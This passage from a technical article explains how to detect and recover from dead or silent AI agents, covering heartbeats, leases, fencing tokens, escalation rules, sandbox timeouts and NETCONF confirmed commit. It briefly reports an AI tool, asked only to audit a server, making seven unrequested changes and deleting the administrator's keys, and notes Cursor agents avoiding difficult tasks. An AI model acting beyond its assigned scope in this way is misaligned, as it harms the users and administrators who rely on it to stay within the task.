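The draft recommends that the server keep the agent's last known state visible but mark it as stale. If the overnight agent's last message listed its task as "working", showing that as current would mislead the staff, while deleting it would remove their best clue to what the agent left unfinished. The server may discard the record after a further period of silence, for which the draft recommends 24 hours. Sparkplug, an Eclipse Foundation specification for using MQTT with industrial equipment, already does something similar by using the last will to tell applications when to treat a disconnected device's data as stale.

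The agent's next message restores it to whatever status the message reports, or "online" if it reports none. This works well for an agent that only lost its connection. An agent that crashed and restarted may have no record of its old task, yet its first heartbeat makes it reachable again and ends the stale marking. The dashboard can then show the abandoned task as "working" again. An optional progress counter or maximum task duration might expose the mistake, but the counter won't help if the restarted agent is busy with something else. HearthNet, by contrast, requires a returning manager to load the current state from the repository and obtain a new lease before it can change anything.

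The draft also includes an optional check to help investigators find the cause. An agent may give the server a web address, and the server may send one request there when the heartbeats stop. A missing response is further evidence that the agent is down, while a response suggests that the agent is running and only its reporting has failed. The agent stays marked as unreachable in either case.

Other designs compete for the same role. One is a draft hosted by the IETF, which develops internet standards. It proposes that agents publish their health at a fixed web address for others to read. A reader that gets no answer has to decide for itself what the silence means.

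### When nobody has to respond

Notification can be useful even when nobody is required to act on it. An orchestrator, the program that hands out tasks, can send new work elsewhere, and other agents can stop waiting for a reply. The Agent Status Protocol requires only that the server notify observers, who then decide what to do. By default, agents using the Synadia Agent Protocol, which runs on the messaging system NATS, send a heartbeat every 30 seconds and count as offline after three missed beats (Connolly, *What's old is new*, 2026). Any program with permission can watch these heartbeats, but none is required to respond.

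If the response depends on a person, faster detection hardly helps. Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and find the problem. Cutting the overnight agent's heartbeat interval from 10 seconds to 1 would bring the announcement forward by 22.5 seconds, but the lock would still be in place 15 minutes later. The instruction "somebody should look into it" also has no deadline, the same problem as with the duty to release the lock eventually.

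One remedy is to send the response along with the signal, as in the draft heartbeat protocol of Constellation, a software framework documented on the site of the German research centre DESY. Each heartbeat carries flags that specify what the receiving programs should do if the sender fails, such as trigger an interrupt or mark the data as degraded. The sender can change the flags with every heartbeat, whereas an MQTT client would have to reconnect to change its will. An MQTT will can also carry a command, since the broker publishes whatever message the client left. For example, the will can be an "off" command addressed to a topic that a heater subscribes to, so that the heater turns off when the broker publishes it.

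| System | Silence before others learn of it | Who learns of it | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT | Up to 1.5 keepalive periods, plus any delay | Subscribers to the will's topic | None |
| HearthNet | 2 heartbeat intervals | The root agent | Close, reissue, retry or refer to a person |
| Agent Status Protocol | 2.5 intervals | Observers | None |
| Synadia Agent Protocol | 3 intervals, 90 seconds by default | Any permitted program that subscribes | None |
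| Constellation | 3 intervals | Subscribed programs | Whatever the sender's flags specify |

Where a person has to judge what to do, the operator needs an escalation rule. It must name who responds, set a deadline for them to acknowledge the alert, and specify what happens if they don't. For the overnight agent, whose last heartbeat arrived at 2:14:00, it might run like this:

1. At 2:14:25, the status server marks the agent as unreachable. A paging service calls the engineer on duty and lists the lock, the order and the route change.
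2. At 2:19:25, if the engineer hasn't acknowledged the call, the service calls a second one.
3. At 2:24:25, if neither has acknowledged, the lock service releases the file and the router returns to its old route.

The last step needs no person, so the rule still works when everyone is asleep. This step makes the notification the first stage of a longer dead man's switch that also checks whether people respond. The list of what the agent held has to come from a log outside the agent, as in HearthNet. The exchange's own timer should cancel the order for 500 contracts without waiting for any of these steps.

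An acknowledgement should also expire. An engineer can acknowledge the call and fall asleep again, and if the acknowledgement disarms the switch permanently, the lock stays in place until morning. The paging service could treat the acknowledgement as a lease of, say, 15 minutes, which the engineer has to renew while working on the problem.

The status server also needs monitoring, because a crashed server sends no alerts, which looks the same as every agent being healthy. The server should therefore send a regular signal to the paging service, which calls somebody if the signal stops. The Agent Status Protocol draft applies this reasoning to sentinel agents, which monitor other agents for signs of attack. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a coordinating agent respond when a sentinel goes silent, for example by reducing the monitored agents' permissions until monitoring resumes.

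The rule also has to cover an agent that returns during the escalation. If the overnight agent restarts at 2:17 and sends a heartbeat, the status server lists it as online again. The heartbeat alone shouldn't cancel the call to the second engineer, because the new process may have no record of the lock, the order or the untested route. The escalation should end only once the agent or a person has accounted for all three.

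## Releasing the task of a silent coding agent

When several agents write code for the same project, each task should have one agent working on it. If that agent dies, another should take over without anybody paging an engineer. The enforcer therefore releases the task by default, putting it back on the list for the next free agent. Releasing a task by mistake does more harm than sending a notification by mistake, because the first agent may still be working when the second one starts.

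### Why plain locks failed at Cursor

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first tried to coordinate many agents on one project. Each agent used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its own status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long or did not release it, and some failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

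A lock with no expiry time depends on its holder to release it. In ordinary code, a programmer writes the release once and it runs every time unless the program crashes, but a language model has to remember to release the lock each time. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) reports that Cursor's agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant, and that more prompting didn't help.

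A lease would have freed the forgotten and abandoned locks, but it would not have stopped agents from changing the shared file without taking the lock. Cursor's next version prevented conflicting changes by rejecting an agent's write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks, and Cursor moved to a hierarchy in which planners create tasks and each worker has its own copy of the code. Separate copies remove most of the need for locks, but somebody still has to notice when a worker dies and give its task to another.

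### How Marcus decides that an agent has gone

Marcus, an open-source coordinator for coding agents, uses leases to release a silent agent's task. It keeps the tasks on a board, and each agent works on its own Git branch, a separate line of changes to the code. The agents connect to Marcus through MCP, a standard way for language models to call outside tools.

Marcus doesn't require agents to send heartbeats. According to its *Resilience and Task Recovery System*, any call to a Marcus tool that includes the agent's name extends the lease, whether the agent is logging a decision, reporting a problem or asking for background on its task. A hung agent makes no calls, so its lease expires even if a background thread is still running.

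Tool calls are still a rough progress signal. An agent running a long test suite on its own machine makes no calls to Marcus, so it looks dead. An agent that repeats the same steps without making progress looks healthy as long as it keeps calling. Marcus logs a warning after ten progress reports on the same task but keeps renewing the lease. Whizbang, which also hands out work under leases, stops renewing after six extensions of 300 seconds, or about half an hour, and lets another worker take over. This frees work held by a hung program but also interrupts any job that needs longer.

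The timeout depends on how far the task has got. The developers lengthened every stage in April 2026, according to comments in Marcus' *Source code for src.core.assignment_lease*:

| Stage of the task | Original lease and grace period | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress report yet | 60 s + 20 s | 180 s + 60 s |
| First report | 90 s + 30 s | 240 s + 60 s |
| About 25 to 75% done | 120 s + 30 s | 300 s + 60 s |
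| Over about 75% done | 60 s + 15 s | 360 s + 90 s |

The last row changed most. The developers had assumed that an agent near the end of a task should report often, so a short timeout would catch a stall quickly. But the final tests, builds and merges left gaps of 161 to 215 seconds between reports, so Marcus kept taking tasks from agents that were about to finish them.

In Marcus, a background monitor checks for expired leases every 60 seconds. It releases a task only if the lease is past its grace period and the agent has been silent for more than five times the median gap between its earlier signals. (The multiple was originally 1.5.) During the grace period, an ordinary tool call can no longer extend the lease because it has already expired, but a progress report causes Marcus to create a new one.

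### One death, second by second

The guide to Marcus follows the death of one agent, A, under the original timeouts. With the newer ones, the same events would unfold like this:

- 0 s: A takes the task and receives a lease of 180 seconds.
- 15 s: A logs a decision, and Marcus extends the lease to second 255.
- 40 s: A reports 15% progress. The lease now runs to second 280 and the grace period to 340.
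- 55 s: Somebody closes the terminal session in which A is running, and A dies.
- 295 s: The monitor finds that the lease has expired but leaves it alone, because the grace period has not.
- 355 s: The monitor looks again. A has been silent for 315 seconds, its usual gap is 25, and five times 25 is only 125. Marcus removes A's name from the task and puts it back on the board.
- 360 s: Agent B asks for work and receives the task, with an instruction to merge A's branch into its own before doing anything else.

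The task went 305 seconds without a worker. Under the original timeouts it would have gone 125 seconds, so the wider timeouts added three minutes in this case.

Merging the branch gives B everything A had committed, meaning saved to Git as a version. A's uncommitted edits stay in its working folder, and the instruction doesn't include looking there. An agent under this kind of coordinator should therefore commit often. B also receives A's last progress figure and note, and errors in these can waste work. In one test run, an agent reported 25% and then 50%, but its lease had expired before the second report, so Marcus discarded the new figure. The next agent started from scratch and wrote 341 lines of redundant code and 506 lines of redundant tests. Marcus now records late progress even when it can't renew the lease.

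In the final stage, a dead agent normally loses its task within 510 seconds (eight and a half minutes) of its last signal. The lease and grace period end 450 seconds after that signal, and the monitor's next check may come up to 60 seconds later.

Comparing the silence with the agent's habits can delay the release. If A usually gave a sign of life every two minutes, Marcus waits until the silence exceeds five times that, or ten minutes. The monitor can add another minute, so release may take eleven. The usual gap can't normally exceed six minutes, because the lease would run out, so release takes at most about 31 minutes (five times six, plus one for the monitor).

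Merge conflicts can also delay release. A conflict arises when two branches have changed the same lines and somebody has to choose between the versions. One agent lost its work because its lease expired while it was resolving a conflict, so the developers had Marcus inspect an agent's files before releasing its task. If Marcus finds an unresolved conflict, it extends the lease by five minutes, at most twice. The agent doesn't have to remember to ask for the extension. But the files of an agent that died during a merge look the same as those of one still working on it, so Marcus extends the leases of dead agents too. In the worst case, it grants the first extension at second 510 and the second at 930, and releases the task at 1,350, after 22 and a half minutes.

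### When the first agent was only slow

Now suppose A is alive. It is 60% of the way through its task and runs a test suite that takes eight minutes, making no calls to Marcus during that time. The lease and grace period end after six minutes, and the monitor releases the task within another minute. When the tests finish, A reports its progress.

If no other agent has taken the task when A reports progress again, A can continue it. Marcus' *Assignment Lease System* shows that the report handler creates a new lease for A when it finds no valid one, so the monitor starts watching A again. The handler also has to mark the task as taken on the board, because creating the lease doesn't do that and another agent could otherwise pick it up.

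But free agents ask Marcus for work about every 30 seconds, so B may well have the task by then. The code that renews a lease looks it up by task and never checks which agent is reporting. It therefore extends B's lease and returns the same answer it would have given A before, so A doesn't learn that it has lost the task and both agents keep working on it.

A and B each have their own branch, so they don't overwrite each other's files. But B starts from A's committed work and both then build the same feature, so someone eventually has to reconcile the two versions. Marcus also mixes up their progress. If A reports 80%, Marcus stores that figure in B's lease. If both agents then die, a third agent would get instructions from Marcus to merge B's branch, with the work there listed as 80% done, when B might have reached only 65%.

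Tasks that affect more than the code are more dangerous, because two agents may both publish a release or both run a script that changes a live database. Separate branches do not prevent this.

Netresearch's *ADR-104* (July 2026), a design for running agents inside the website content-management system TYPO3, makes sure that the first worker finds out it has lost its run. Each run is a database row that records which worker claimed it and when the lease expires. At the end of every step, the worker renews its lease with a command that amounts to "extend this run if it is still running and still mine". If the command changes no row, the worker has lost the run. It stops at once and doesn't mark the run as finished or failed, since the row may belong to another worker. The worker renews its lease before saving the step's record, so a displaced worker can't add entries to its successor's log.

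Netresearch took similar care with the reaper, the program that looks for expired leases and puts the runs back in the queue. A worker may renew its lease just after the reaper has read it as expired, and an unconditional update would then take the run from a live worker. The reaper's update therefore checks again that the lease is expired. The database carries out this check and the change as one indivisible operation, so the update has no effect if the worker has already renewed.

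Marcus has no such last-moment check. After deciding that A is gone, it posts a comment to the board and then deletes whatever lease the task has at that point. If A's progress report creates a new lease in between, Marcus deletes that lease and releases the task anyway.

Netresearch also lets each run return to the queue at most three times, whether its lease expired or it hit a temporary fault such as an overloaded model provider. After that, the run counts as failed. Without a limit, a task that crashes every agent assigned to it would pass from one to the next indefinitely.

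The task tracker Beads follows the same principle. According to *bd heartbeat*, only the current owner can renew a lease, and a failed renewal is the worker's signal to stop. The operator can also add a grace period before another worker can take the task, to protect a worker that paused briefly or whose clock is slightly wrong.

### Stopping before the enforcer acts

A worker in the TYPO3 design stops soon after it loses its run, but by then a second worker may have started. Suppose a worker starts a step that emails a customer, but its machine freezes for ten minutes before sending the email. The reaper puts the run back in the queue, and a second worker sends the email. The first machine then recovers, sends the email again, and only then tries to renew its lease.

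To avoid an overlap, the holder has to stop by itself before the enforcer can act. It times the lease on its own clock, like the workstations in Gray and Cheriton's scheme. It should start counting when it sends a renewal, not when the reply arrives. Say a lease lasts 60 seconds. The holder sends a renewal at second 0, the enforcer receives it at second 2, and the reply comes back at second 5. The enforcer may give the task away at second 62. A holder that counts from the reply works until second 65, so for three seconds there can be two holders. A holder that counts from sending the renewal stops at second 60, two seconds before the enforcer may act, and a slower network only widens that gap.

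The two clocks don't need to show the same time, but they have to run at nearly the same speed. Let the lease last *D* seconds, let each clock run fast or slow by at most a fraction *ρ*, and let the holder need *c* seconds to stop completely. The holder starts to stop when its own clock shows *D* − *m* seconds since it sent the renewal, where *m* is a safety margin. In the worst case the message arrives instantly, the holder's clock runs slow and the enforcer's runs fast. The holder then finishes stopping after (*D* − *m*) / (1 − *ρ*) + *c* true seconds, and the enforcer acts after *D* / (1 + *ρ*). The first must not exceed the second, and a margin of

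*m* = 2*ρD* + *c*

is always enough.

With a 300-second lease and clocks that gain or lose at most one part in 10,000 (about nine seconds a day), clock error requires a margin of only 0.06 seconds. If the agent also needs five seconds to shut down its tests and other programs, the margin should be 5.06 seconds. If the lease instead specified a time of day at which to stop, an agent whose clock was 20 seconds behind would stop 20 seconds late.

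*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, October 2026) describes a runtime for agents on supercomputers that uses this rule. An agent may start a simulation that runs as many parallel processes. The runtime wraps each process in a supervisor, a small program that sends signed heartbeats to a group of coordinators and receives leases in return. Using its own clock, the supervisor sets each lease to expire at the time it sent the heartbeat plus the length of the lease, minus a margin. It checks the lease every 100 milliseconds, pauses the process if the lease has lapsed and resumes it when a new one arrives. The runtime doesn't reassign a paused process's work, but a coordinator that did could use the same rule.

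Ordinary code tracks the time here, which is safer than relying on a language model to track it while working on a task.

Stopping an agent must also stop everything it has started. An agent's tools may launch programs in separate process groups, which a signal to the agent's own group doesn't reach. In a test of an early version of Metere's runtime, 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors were killed. The later version finds all of a process's descendants and signals each one. Coding agents need this too, because a test run or deployment script can continue after the agent has stopped.

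The margin can't stop a command that the holder has already sent, which may sit in a network queue until after the lease has passed to another holder. It also doesn't help if the machine is suspended and its clock stops. Linux's standard clock for measuring intervals doesn't count time spent in suspension, so a supervisor that relied on it could resume after an hour and calculate that its lease still had 20 seconds to run.

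### Refusing the earlier holder

In these cases the resource itself has to reject the old holder, which it can do with a fencing token, a number that rises with each new lease. Suppose agent A receives lease 33 for a task that updates a configuration file. A's machine freezes, the lease expires and agent B receives lease 34. Each command to the file store carries the sender's lease number, and the store records the highest number it has received. Once B has written with number 34, the store refuses A's delayed write with number 33, regardless of how long A was frozen or what its clock shows.

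The store can still accept a delayed write from A after B receives its lease but before B's first write. If B has already read the file by then, B's write will overwrite a change it has not read. To prevent this, B should present its number when it first reads the file, or the lock service should pass the new number to the store before it gives B the lease.

Resonate, which delivers tasks to workers, applies the idea to the task record. Each time a task returns to the pool, its version number goes up, and a worker has to present the current number with every operation that changes the task. A displaced worker can't mark the task as complete, because its number is out of date. Checking only the worker's name, as the TYPO3 design does, is less safe, because if a worker lost a run and later claimed it again under the same name, a leftover process from the first attempt would pass the check.

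Marcus could adopt this with little effort. It would number its leases, require the number in every progress report, and tell any agent that reports an outdated number to stop. It could also put the number in each agent's branch name and allow only the branch with the current number to be merged into the shared code. B could still consult A's late commits, but they couldn't enter the project by accident.

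Many of the services that agents use can't check such a number. A mail server, for example, will send the same message for both A and B. The remedy is to route the action through a program that does check, as HearthNet does with the software in front of each household device. That program can refuse only commands it hasn't yet passed on, so the time margin also helps by making it less likely that an old holder is still sending commands when a new one begins.

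### Timers that never fire

These measures protect against releasing a task while the agent is still working on it. The opposite fault, a timer that fails to fire when it should, is harder to notice because it has no visible effect as long as agents finish their tasks normally.

Marcus had such a fault in its monitor, a background job in a Python program. The monitor runs in an event loop, a scheduler that gives each job its turn. Marcus' web server starts its own event loop, but a monitor created during setup belonged to a different one, which had stopped by the time the first request arrived. As a result, the monitor never checked the leases, although their expiry times were correct.

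Marcus now starts the monitor when an agent first asks for a task, by which time the right loop is running. After a restart, some time may pass before an agent asks, but the delay does little harm because a released task is of no use until an agent wants one. Losing handoff notes is a bigger problem. Marcus keeps the instruction to merge the dead agent's branch only in memory, so if Marcus restarts after releasing a task but before another agent takes it, the next agent doesn't receive the instruction, though a comment on the board still records it. According to Marcus' *Orphan Task Recovery (Safety Net)*, the routine that compares saved assignments with the board after a restart does not run automatically.

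A release can also be incomplete. Marcus records who has which task both on the board and in the server's memory. If the trigger works but the code that clears the memory isn't connected, the board shows the task as available while the server still treats it as taken and offers it to nobody.

Electric's agent server had a bug in its heartbeat code. When an agent claimed work, the server set the lease to expire 30 seconds later. Each heartbeat then replaced that expiry time with a new one, or with an empty value if the caller supplied none, and the only caller in the live system never supplied one. The developer kevin-dp explained in May 2026, in *fix(agents-server): preserve consumer_claims.lease_expires_at across heartbeats*, that the first heartbeat, about ten seconds in, therefore erased the expiry time for good. A reaper that searches for expiry times in the past never finds an empty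 one, so it would miss any agent that died after its first heartbeat.

Electric had no reaper at the time, so the fault did no damage. With the proposed repair, a heartbeat changes the expiry time only if it includes a new one. This preserves the original deadline without extending it, so every agent that works for more than 30 seconds will have an expired lease. If Electric later adds a reaper that checks only the expiry time, it will take work away from healthy agents, and the repair will have replaced a missed trigger with a false one. To prevent this, the reaper would also have to check the time of the last heartbeat, or heartbeats would have to renew the lease.

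The empty value was dangerous because the database search treated "no expiry time" as "not expired". The TYPO3 reaper deliberately skips runs whose expiry time is zero, because they belong to interactive users and have no lease. If a bug reset a worker's expiry time to zero, the reaper would skip that worker's run too. A separate field for the kind of run would let the reaper raise an alarm when a worker's run has no expiry time.

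Developers can test for such faults by killing an agent on purpose and checking that another receives its task, as an automated test in Marcus does. A test before release can miss a fault that appears only on the live server, as the mismatch between event loops shows. An operator can also test the live server with a dummy agent that claims a harmless task every hour and then goes silent. With Marcus' current timeouts, the task should be back on the board within 180 + 60 + 60 seconds, or five minutes. If it is still assigned after six minutes, a separate program should alert the staff.

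## Shutting down an idle agent's machine

When a coordinator such as Marcus takes a task away from a dead agent, the agent's machine may stay on, and its operator keeps paying for it. Many operators run agents in sandboxes, which are temporary rented machines that isolate each agent's programs from others. The provider reclaims a sandbox after a set period, so the provider is the enforcer and the whole machine is the resource. A false trigger can destroy the agent's work, and even a correct one doesn't cancel the overnight agent's order on the exchange.

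### One clock for idleness, one for total lifetime

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives each session with an agent its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* describes two timers for each machine:

- The idle timeout ends the machine after 15 minutes without activity by default. Each new request to the session resets it.
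- The maximum lifetime is eight hours by default. It starts when AgentCore creates the machine, and nothing can reset it.

The operator can set the idle timeout and the lifetime anywhere between 60 seconds and eight hours, as long as the timeout is no longer than the lifetime. For a second type of machine, called Instances, the upper limit is 14 days. AWS added that option in August 2026, according to InfoQ (2026).

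When either timer runs out, AgentCore spends up to 15 seconds on final logging and similar work, then destroys the machine along with its memory and, by default, its files. The session's identifier still works. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the next request with it gets a new machine, and both timers start again. The conversation seems to continue for the user, but the agent has lost everything it didn't save elsewhere.

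The lifetime limit is for agents that never go idle. An agent stuck in a loop looks busy, so only this limit can end it, and even that may not be enough. In *Runaway Agent Issue*, an AgentCore user describes a looping agent whose container kept calling a language model after AWS had marked its session as terminated. This is one user's account, but it is a reason to put a separate spending limit on the agent's model calls.

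### What counts as activity

AgentCore counts a session as active while it handles a request or runs a command. It can't detect on its own that an agent is still working in the background after replying to the user. Suppose a user asks a coding agent at 10:00 p.m. for a build that takes 40 minutes. The agent starts the build in the background, replies "started" at 10:01 and sends nothing more. At about 10:16, AgentCore shuts down the machine with the build less than half done.

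To prevent this, the agent's program has to report that it is busy. AgentCore regularly pings the program, which returns `Healthy` if it is free or `HealthyBusy` if it has background work. If it returns `HealthyBusy`, the build runs to 10:41, and the machine shuts down at about 10:56 if nobody sends another request. AWS's *Handle Asynchronous and Long Running Agents* describes two ways to return the right status. The developer can register each background task when it starts and mark it complete when it ends, so that AWS's software answers the pings, or can write the code that answers them.

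In AWS's sample code, the background job marks itself complete in its last line. If the job fails before that line, the task is never marked complete, and the machine keeps reporting that it is busy until it reaches its eight-hour limit. The completion call belongs in a block that runs whether the job succeeds or fails.

AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* describes a subtler fault. A ping response can include the time the status last changed, and AgentCore measures idleness from that time. Some developers fill in the current time on every ping, so an idle machine always appears to have just become idle. It then runs to its maximum lifetime, and under heavy use the operator reaches its session limit and can't start new sessions.

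Waiting for a person is harder to classify. If an agent asks for approval at 6 p.m. and the answer comes at 9 a.m., the 15-hour wait is longer than any microVM on AgentCore can run. Reporting `HealthyBusy` would only keep an unused machine running for eight hours. The agent should save its plan and question to durable storage and let the machine shut down. The approval then arrives as a new request, and a new machine loads the plan. This also works for an agent waiting for a job on another company's servers, if something sends the agent a request when the job ends.

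AWS also rents out microVMs directly through its Lambda service, which measures activity differently. Only incoming requests count, according to AWS's *IdlePolicy*, so an agent that compiles code or calls a language model for 20 minutes without receiving a request is considered idle. Because the platform doesn't rely on the agent's own report, an agent that wrongly reports being busy can't keep the machine running, but the platform also can't detect background work. AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs* therefore advises developers of programs that work in the background to turn off automatic suspension or choose a suitable idle period.

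E2B, a company that rents sandboxes for agents, uses a countdown instead. Its *How long does a sandbox live?* gives a default of five minutes, which the program controlling the sandbox can extend, much as a trading agent extends Kraken's timer. If the controlling program crashes, the sandbox expires even if the agent inside is halfway through a build. If the program keeps extending the countdown for an agent that has hung, the sandbox runs until it reaches the plan's limit on continuous running (one hour or 24 hours on the standard plans).

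Agent Sandbox is an open-source project for running these machines on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of computers. It ends a sandbox at the date and time the operator sets, whatever the agent is doing. If the operator sets no time, the sandbox never expires.

A separate setting removes a sandbox some time after its program has finished, but the Agent Sandbox project warns that this cleanup may never run. By default, Kubernetes restarts a container whenever its program exits, so the sandbox never counts as finished and becomes what the project calls a "zombie sandbox", which keeps using resources. A program that crashes at every start has the same effect. The operator can avoid both problems by turning off restarts for one-off jobs and setting a fixed end time for everything else.

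### Delete the machine, pause it or keep its disk

At E2B, the operator chooses in advance what happens when the countdown ends. By default, E2B kills the sandbox, which permanently destroys its files and memory. The operator can choose to pause it instead, which saves its files and memory, including running programs. E2B keeps a paused sandbox indefinitely and doesn't charge for it. Resuming takes about a second. Pausing takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory, so a sandbox with 8 GiB takes roughly half a minute.

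Pausing is the better setting for most agents with work in progress, because an agent killed by mistake may lose everything, while a mistaken pause does little harm. Killing works well for a sandbox that runs one script and returns the result immediately.

A pause can still lose the sandbox's memory. If the host computer is busy with an earlier snapshot of the sandbox, E2B keeps the sandbox running and retries for up to about two minutes. If the pause still fails, E2B saves only the disk. E2B is introducing this fallback region by region and says it doesn't happen under normal conditions. After a disk-only save, an agent has to start again unless it wrote its plan to disk after each step.

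Operators can also save only the disk. This snapshot is smaller and quicker to make, but resuming from it requires a reboot that takes several seconds, and the programs have to be started again. E2B can wake a fully paused sandbox when a request arrives, but not one with only its disk saved, because no program would be running after the reboot to receive the request. The controlling program has to resume that sandbox explicitly.

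On Kubernetes, Agent Sandbox always deletes the running container at the sandbox's end time. Its default policy, `Retain`, keeps the sandbox's record and any storage volumes the operator attached, while `Delete` removes those too. Files that the agent wrote outside an attached volume are lost under both policies. If a developer uses the project's Python library to shut a sandbox down after a set number of seconds, the library applies `Delete`, which removes volumes that `Retain` would have kept.

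Agent Sandbox can also suspend a machine, which stops the container and keeps the volumes, but only when a person or another program requests it. On Google's managed version of Kubernetes, another tool also saves the contents of memory, as Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* describes.

AgentCore normally deletes the files, but AWS offers an optional folder, still in preview, that survives the shutdown. It holds up to 1 GB per session, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026). AgentCore copies files to durable storage while the agent works and copies the rest during an orderly shutdown, so a sudden crash could lose the latest changes. According to AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)*, AgentCore empties the folder after 14 days without a request or when the agent's version is updated. If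 the operator deploys even a small fix while an agent is waiting overnight for approval, the agent loses the plan it saved there.

| Default action | What survives | What still costs money | What the agent needs on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the machine | Only what the agent saved elsewhere | Nothing for the machine | A new machine and its saved work |
| Pause with memory | Files, memory and running programs | Nothing at E2B; snapshot storage on AWS Lambda | New connections, valid credentials and a check of its leases |
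| Stop and keep the disk | Files on the saved disk or volume | Nothing at E2B; volume storage on Kubernetes | The same, after restarting its programs |

AWS Lambda combines two of these actions by first suspending an idle machine, preserving its memory, and later deleting it. In one of AWS's examples, it suspends the machine after 15 minutes without a request and deletes it after another 30. The agent can therefore resume where it left off if an approval arrives within 45 minutes of the last request, but not later. Suspended time also counts towards the machine's total limit of eight hours, so a longer setting wouldn't preserve the agent overnight. E2B could keep a paused sandbox for weeks.

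### Waking up in the past

An agent restored from memory continues at the next instruction, as if no time had passed. Its network connections have closed, and a password or access token valid for an hour may have expired. These faults at least produce errors. If the agent was waiting for the reply to a payment request when the machine paused, the payment may have gone through, so the agent should check before trying again.

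Stale beliefs are more dangerous because they may produce no error. For example, the agent's memory may still record a file lock that passed to another program hours ago. Unless the file store checks fencing tokens, the agent has to ask the lock service which locks it still holds before doing anything else.

AWS Lambda lets developers run these checks when it restores a machine. Before suspending the machine, Lambda calls a routine in the developer's program that can save data and close connections. After restoring it, Lambda calls a second routine that can renew credentials, reconnect and check the agent's state, and holds back incoming requests until that routine succeeds. But the program must be running to execute the second routine, so a background loop that froze halfway through a task could take its next step before the checks are complete. The first routine should therefore stop the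 loop, and the second should restart it once the checks have passed.

### Saving finished work before deleting the machine

An agent may finish its task while nobody is connected, leaving the only copy of the result on a machine that the provider is about to delete. TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications, has a cleanup routine for this case. Its sandbox library lets an agent keep working after the user closes the browser, and the agent writes its output to a journal inside the sandbox. Normally the application's server saves the finished conversation to permanent storage, but it stops following the run when the user leaves.

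TanStack's *Reaping & Retention* describes how the routine, `reapDetachedRuns`, deals with such runs:

1. It lists the runs that nobody is watching, including those still within their time limit.
2. If a run has passed the limit, it cancels the run and brings it to an end.
3. For every other run, it reads the end of the journal, where an exit marker shows that the agent has finished. If there is no marker, or the sandbox doesn't answer, it leaves the run alone.
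4. If the agent has finished, it replays the journal through the application's usual code, which saves the conversation.
5. It destroys the sandbox only once the run's record shows that the run has ended.

Reversing the last two steps would destroy the journal before anything had copied it. The third step also matters. TanStack rejected a simpler routine that would replay every run for a few seconds to see whether it ends, because the replay code always marks the run as ended and closes its log. A healthy agent's run would then drop off the list of runs to clean up, and no later sweep would remove its sandbox.

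The developer has to schedule this routine because the library doesn't run it automatically, and TanStack gives no warning at setup if nobody does. Without the routine, the time limit has no effect, since nothing else reads it. An abandoned agent keeps spending money on model calls, and its sandbox keeps costing money after the agent finishes. Anyone who connects to the run's log waits indefinitely for it to end. Finished work stays in the journal until the user returns, but is lost if the provider deletes the sandbox first.

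The provider's own timeout can destroy unsaved work even when the routine runs. With a 30-minute limit and a sweep every five minutes, an abandoned run can last 35 minutes before the routine reaches it, or longer if there is a backlog. E2B's default timeout would kill the sandbox after five minutes. TanStack recommends a provider timeout as a backstop, but it must be longer than the sum of the time limit, the sweep interval and the time needed to save the work.

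TanStack advises basing the time limit on how long the slowest 1% of tasks take, not on how long users are willing to wait. If a coding agent can reasonably need 20 minutes, a 30-minute limit is tight and an hour is defensible. A sweep that finds nothing to do takes only one database query, so a developer can run one every minute.

Deleting the sandbox can also fail. By then the routine has saved the work and marked the run as ended, so no later sweep will retry the deletion, and the sandbox may keep costing money. The failure appears only in the results of the sweep that attempted the deletion, so the developer should connect those results to an alert.

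A second TanStack routine deletes old journals from sandboxes that stay in use, but keeps any journal it can't establish is safe to delete. It keeps the journal of a run paused for a person's approval, because the agent will need it to continue. It also guards against a failure in the tool that lists recent files. On some systems that tool fails and returns an empty list. A program that took the empty list to mean that no journal was recent would delete them all, including those of agents still at work.

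## Undoing a change that nobody confirmed

Deleting a silent agent's machine doesn't undo the changes the agent made to other machines, such as the overnight agent's untested route on the firm's router. Changes to remote equipment are especially risky because a mistake can cut the connection needed to repair it. In Rentier Digital's *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, a user describes asking an AI tool only to audit a server. Within thirty seconds, the tool had made seven changes, which broke the settings for SSH, the service for remote logins, and deleted the keys that let the administrator in. The tool then restarted SSH, which failed to start, and the user could no longer connect.

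Network engineers can use confirmed commit, in which a device applies a change, starts a timer and restores the old configuration unless a confirmation arrives in time. An engineer who loses the connection only has to wait for the device to undo the change.

### Confirmed commit in NETCONF

NETCONF is a standard protocol for configuring routers, firewalls and switches. A client edits a draft of the configuration and then commits it, which puts it into effect. Enns (2011), in *RFC 6241 NETCONF Protocol*, gives these rules for a confirmed commit:

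1. Arm: the client sends a commit marked "confirmed". The device applies the change and starts a timer of 600 seconds, unless the client specifies another length.
2. Extend: a further confirmed commit restarts the timer.
3. Disarm: an ordinary commit makes the change permanent.
4. Fire: if no ordinary commit arrives in time, the device restores the configuration it had before the change.

The client can also cancel the change without waiting for the timer. The device must restore the old configuration before the timer expires if it reboots or if the client's session ends for any reason. If an agent's process crashes and its connection closes, the device can therefore undo the change within seconds. If the network fails silently, the device may not detect that the session has ended, but it will still restore the old configuration when the timer expires.

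The session rule is a problem when a correct change breaks the session, for example by giving the device a new address. NETCONF's "persist" option solves this by letting the client attach a token to the confirmed commit, so that the change survives the end of the session. Any session that presents the token can confirm or cancel the commit. *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a message on the IETF mailing list, describes surviving such a disconnection as the option's main benefit. The token also lets an engineer confirm a good change after the agent has crashed. But a crash no longer triggers an early restoration, so a bad change stays until the timer ends.

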